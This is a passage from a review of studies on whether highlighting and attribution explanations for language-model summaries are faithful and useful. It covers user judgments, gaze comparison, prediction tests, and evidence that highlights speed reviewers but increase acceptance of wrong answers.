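Participants' judgments of the scoring methods also differed from the deletion test results. For the same summarizer and dataset, C-LIME and L-SHAP had tied in that test, well ahead of PartitionSHAP. Participants judged C-LIME significantly more faithful than L-SHAP, but their judgments of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP didn't differ significantly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the study agrees with the automated results overall, which seems generous given these comparisons.

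The two kinds of result can differ because the participants saw the article, the summary and the coloured maps, but not what happened when someone removed a sentence. They could judge only whether the colours fell where they expected. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures perceived fidelity. They argue that the participants' experience with language models makes their judgments more valuable, but people can know how such models work in general without knowing which sentence a particular model used.

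A small majority (56.2%) preferred maps that divide important sentences into phrases, while 43.8% preferred whole sentences, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Letting readers choose the units

If readers disagree over which text units to use, a tool can let them choose their own. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then select any stretch of text to score separately. Users also define what to explain, such as whether the answer contains "no". The program removes units, has the model generate ten answers for each altered text, and uses the share of answers that meet the user's condition to estimate Shapley values. This would suit someone tracing the source of a doubtful phrase in a closed model's summary, for example by setting the condition to "contains 'summer'".

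The choice of text units can affect what readers learn from the scores. In one example, a model advises a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Sentence-level scores highlight the sentences about the restaurant's dish and the customer's taste, but don't show whether the model took into account that tartare was the only dish. When the user separates "specialize in steak tartare" from "signature and only dish", both phrases get high scores. The tool's fidelity measure, based on removing and adding text in order of score, rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Some of that rise is expected, because smaller units let the program remove the decisive words without the filler around them.

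In the first part of the user study, ten people made explanations for five kinds of task, including answering questions, judging reviews and understanding long texts, but not summarization. The six with machine-learning experience rated the tool 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use, and the four novices rated it 3.0. Both groups said it helped them understand the model, which the experienced users rated 5.8 and the novices 6.3.

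Four other people with machine-learning experience then compared these explanations with automatic ones, choosing the most helpful of three. They chose the explanation with human-set units 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Each person judged ten sets, so these percentages are based on at most 40 choices. On a task about improving a prompt, half of the choices went to PartitionSHAP.

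The result shows what the judges preferred, and the tool's design may favour that preference. People who can keep regrouping the text until a map makes sense to them will tend to produce maps that make sense to others. Boyle and colleagues recognise the risk of confirmation bias and display the fidelity measure partly to counter it. A tester could find out whether human-set units also improve understanding by asking the judges to predict the model's answer after a change to the text.

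### Where people look when they summarize

Eye movements offer a comparison that doesn't depend on opinions. *Analyzing Interpretability of Summarization Model with Eye-gaze Information* (Ikhwantri, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2024) compared scores for BART with the words people looked at while writing summaries. One dataset had 26 summaries by 13 people of six short texts that averaged 141 words. The other had 33 summaries by 11 people of three texts that averaged 867 words. The researchers made BART process the human summaries word by word, so that its scores and the eye movements related to the same summaries.

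The researchers tried both the maximum and the mean to combine each source word's scores across the summary words. Suppose one source word scores 0.9 for one of ten summary words and 0 for the others, while another scores 0.2 for all ten. The maximum ranks the first word higher (0.9 against 0.2), but the mean ranks the second higher (0.2 against 0.09).

The table gives the average rank correlation between the combined word scores and how many times people's eyes rested on each word. The figures are for BART fine-tuned on XSum.

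| Method | Short texts, maximum | Short texts, mean | Long texts, maximum | Long texts, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | **0.545** | **0.488** | **0.395** | **0.281** |
| Gradient norm | 0.441 | 0.227 | 0.269 | 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.433 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.064 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.219 | −0.029 | 0.076 | 0.102 |

Attention matched gaze best in every column, and the maximum usually gave higher correlations than the mean. When the researchers compared attention with gaze separately for each summary word, the correlation was only about 0.18 on the short texts and 0.04 on the long ones. The source words that mattered to people and to the model therefore overlapped somewhat overall, but much less for individual summary words.

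The results for whole sentences are hard to trust. The short texts had about six sentences each, and even random scores had a correlation of 0.292 with gaze. Ranking the sentences by their order in the text gave a correlation of 0.762, higher than any model's scores, probably because most of these texts were news articles with the main facts at the top.

The researchers then removed text and measured how much the model's summaries still overlapped with the human ones. Removing the words or sentences with the most attention reduced the overlap much more than removing random text did. Removing the text people had looked at most reduced it less than removing the text the model scored highly, and often less than removing random text. Ikhwantri and colleagues conclude that the model relies on different parts of the source than people do.

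An alternative explanation is that gaze is only a rough guide to what people rely on. A writer may look back at a hard name to check its spelling, or rest their eyes on a line while thinking about the next sentence. Either way, highlights that match human gaze don't necessarily show what the model relied on. In Xu and Durrett's tests on BART, integrated gradients did better than attention at finding the words the model needed, although attention matches human gaze more closely.

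### Predicting what a model will do

Tasks with right and wrong answers can show whether explanations help, whatever readers think of them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether explanations make a model's behaviour easier to predict. The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini. It received a passage, a question about it and a smaller model's answer, then predicted how the smaller model would answer a second question about the same passage. It predicted once with an explanation of the first answer and once without.

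Most of the explanations came from MExGen's scores, put into words in a fixed form such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of explanation improved the share of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
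| Highest-scoring sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| MExGen's selection, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A sentence was far more useful than a single word, which fits the complaint that isolated coloured words don't give a reason. But presentation mattered almost as much as content. Adding a word to the sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, and fluent rewording removed most of the benefit.

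It is less clear that the predictor learned anything about the particular model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of the other two models, the gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama's own answers. Much of the gain therefore came from information about the passage. Highlighted sentences may have helped in the same way, by directing the predictor to an important part of the text.

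The gains for sentences also didn't appear in a second test, in which a small model learned from the explanations during training. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match what people would learn, and whether the results hold for abstractive summarization.

### Checking a text, saving time and missing errors

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, timed people who check machine-written summaries as part of their job. Their participants were two experienced legal editors, who reviewed and corrected summaries of the allegations in court cases. Each editor worked on some cases with highlights and on others without. The researchers tested two kinds of highlight:

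- Attention highlights coloured the case in many shades of blue, according to the summarizer's attention averaged over the whole summary.
- Overlap highlights used a single shade for the sentences whose wording best matched the summary.

The median time per case was 83 seconds with attention highlights and 148 seconds without them, and the median saving was 37%. With overlap highlights, the median time was 118 seconds, compared with 120 seconds without them. The editors also said they preferred attention highlights, so their preference matched the measured times here.

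This isn't good evidence that attention is faithful, or even that it saved the editors time. The attention display coloured far more text, which let the editors skim the case and find details to add to the summary. A fairer comparison would use the same shades and amount of colour for both kinds of score. The researchers also didn't measure the quality of the edited summaries, so some of the time saved could have come from less careful checking.

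The editors' comments give some support to that possibility. One said that the highlights showed the system had looked at the whole case, "so even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". An editor also felt confident that a case involved no injuries, because light blue highlights would have marked them. But the program had attention scores for only the first 4,800 words of a case and set the rest to zero, so a lack of colour beyond that point would not show that injuries were absent. The highlights did help an editor catch at least one error, a summary that described an insurance case as a car accident.

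*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) measured misplaced trust directly by having 63 students decide whether a language model's answers to maths and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw coloured links that the model itself had marked between facts in the question and facts in the answer. The others saw the same answers without colour.

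| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made the students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The results varied widely within each group, so the small gain on correct answers could be due to chance, but the larger loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

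Nguyen and colleagues point out that most real answers are correct, so highlights could still raise readers' overall accuracy. With the students' rates, they do so when more than about 75% of the answers are correct. At 90%, overall accuracy rises from 78.2% to 81.5%, but the wrong answers that slip through also rise from 2.8 to 4.5 per hundred answers, which is a worse result for someone whose job is to catch mistakes.

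A highlight on sentence 3 could mislead a hurried reader of the bridge summary in the same way, although these were not summaries and the highlights were not attribution scores.

People who check a text without such links can make the opposite mistake and mark correct information as wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators marked errors in short texts based on longer sources. Experts reviewed 20 annotations of each error type and found that slightly over half of those were false alarms. The researchers suspect that annotators marked information as an error when they couldn't find it quickly in a long source. A link to the right passage might have prevented many of the false alarms, if the annotators had read the passage instead of accepting the link as proof.
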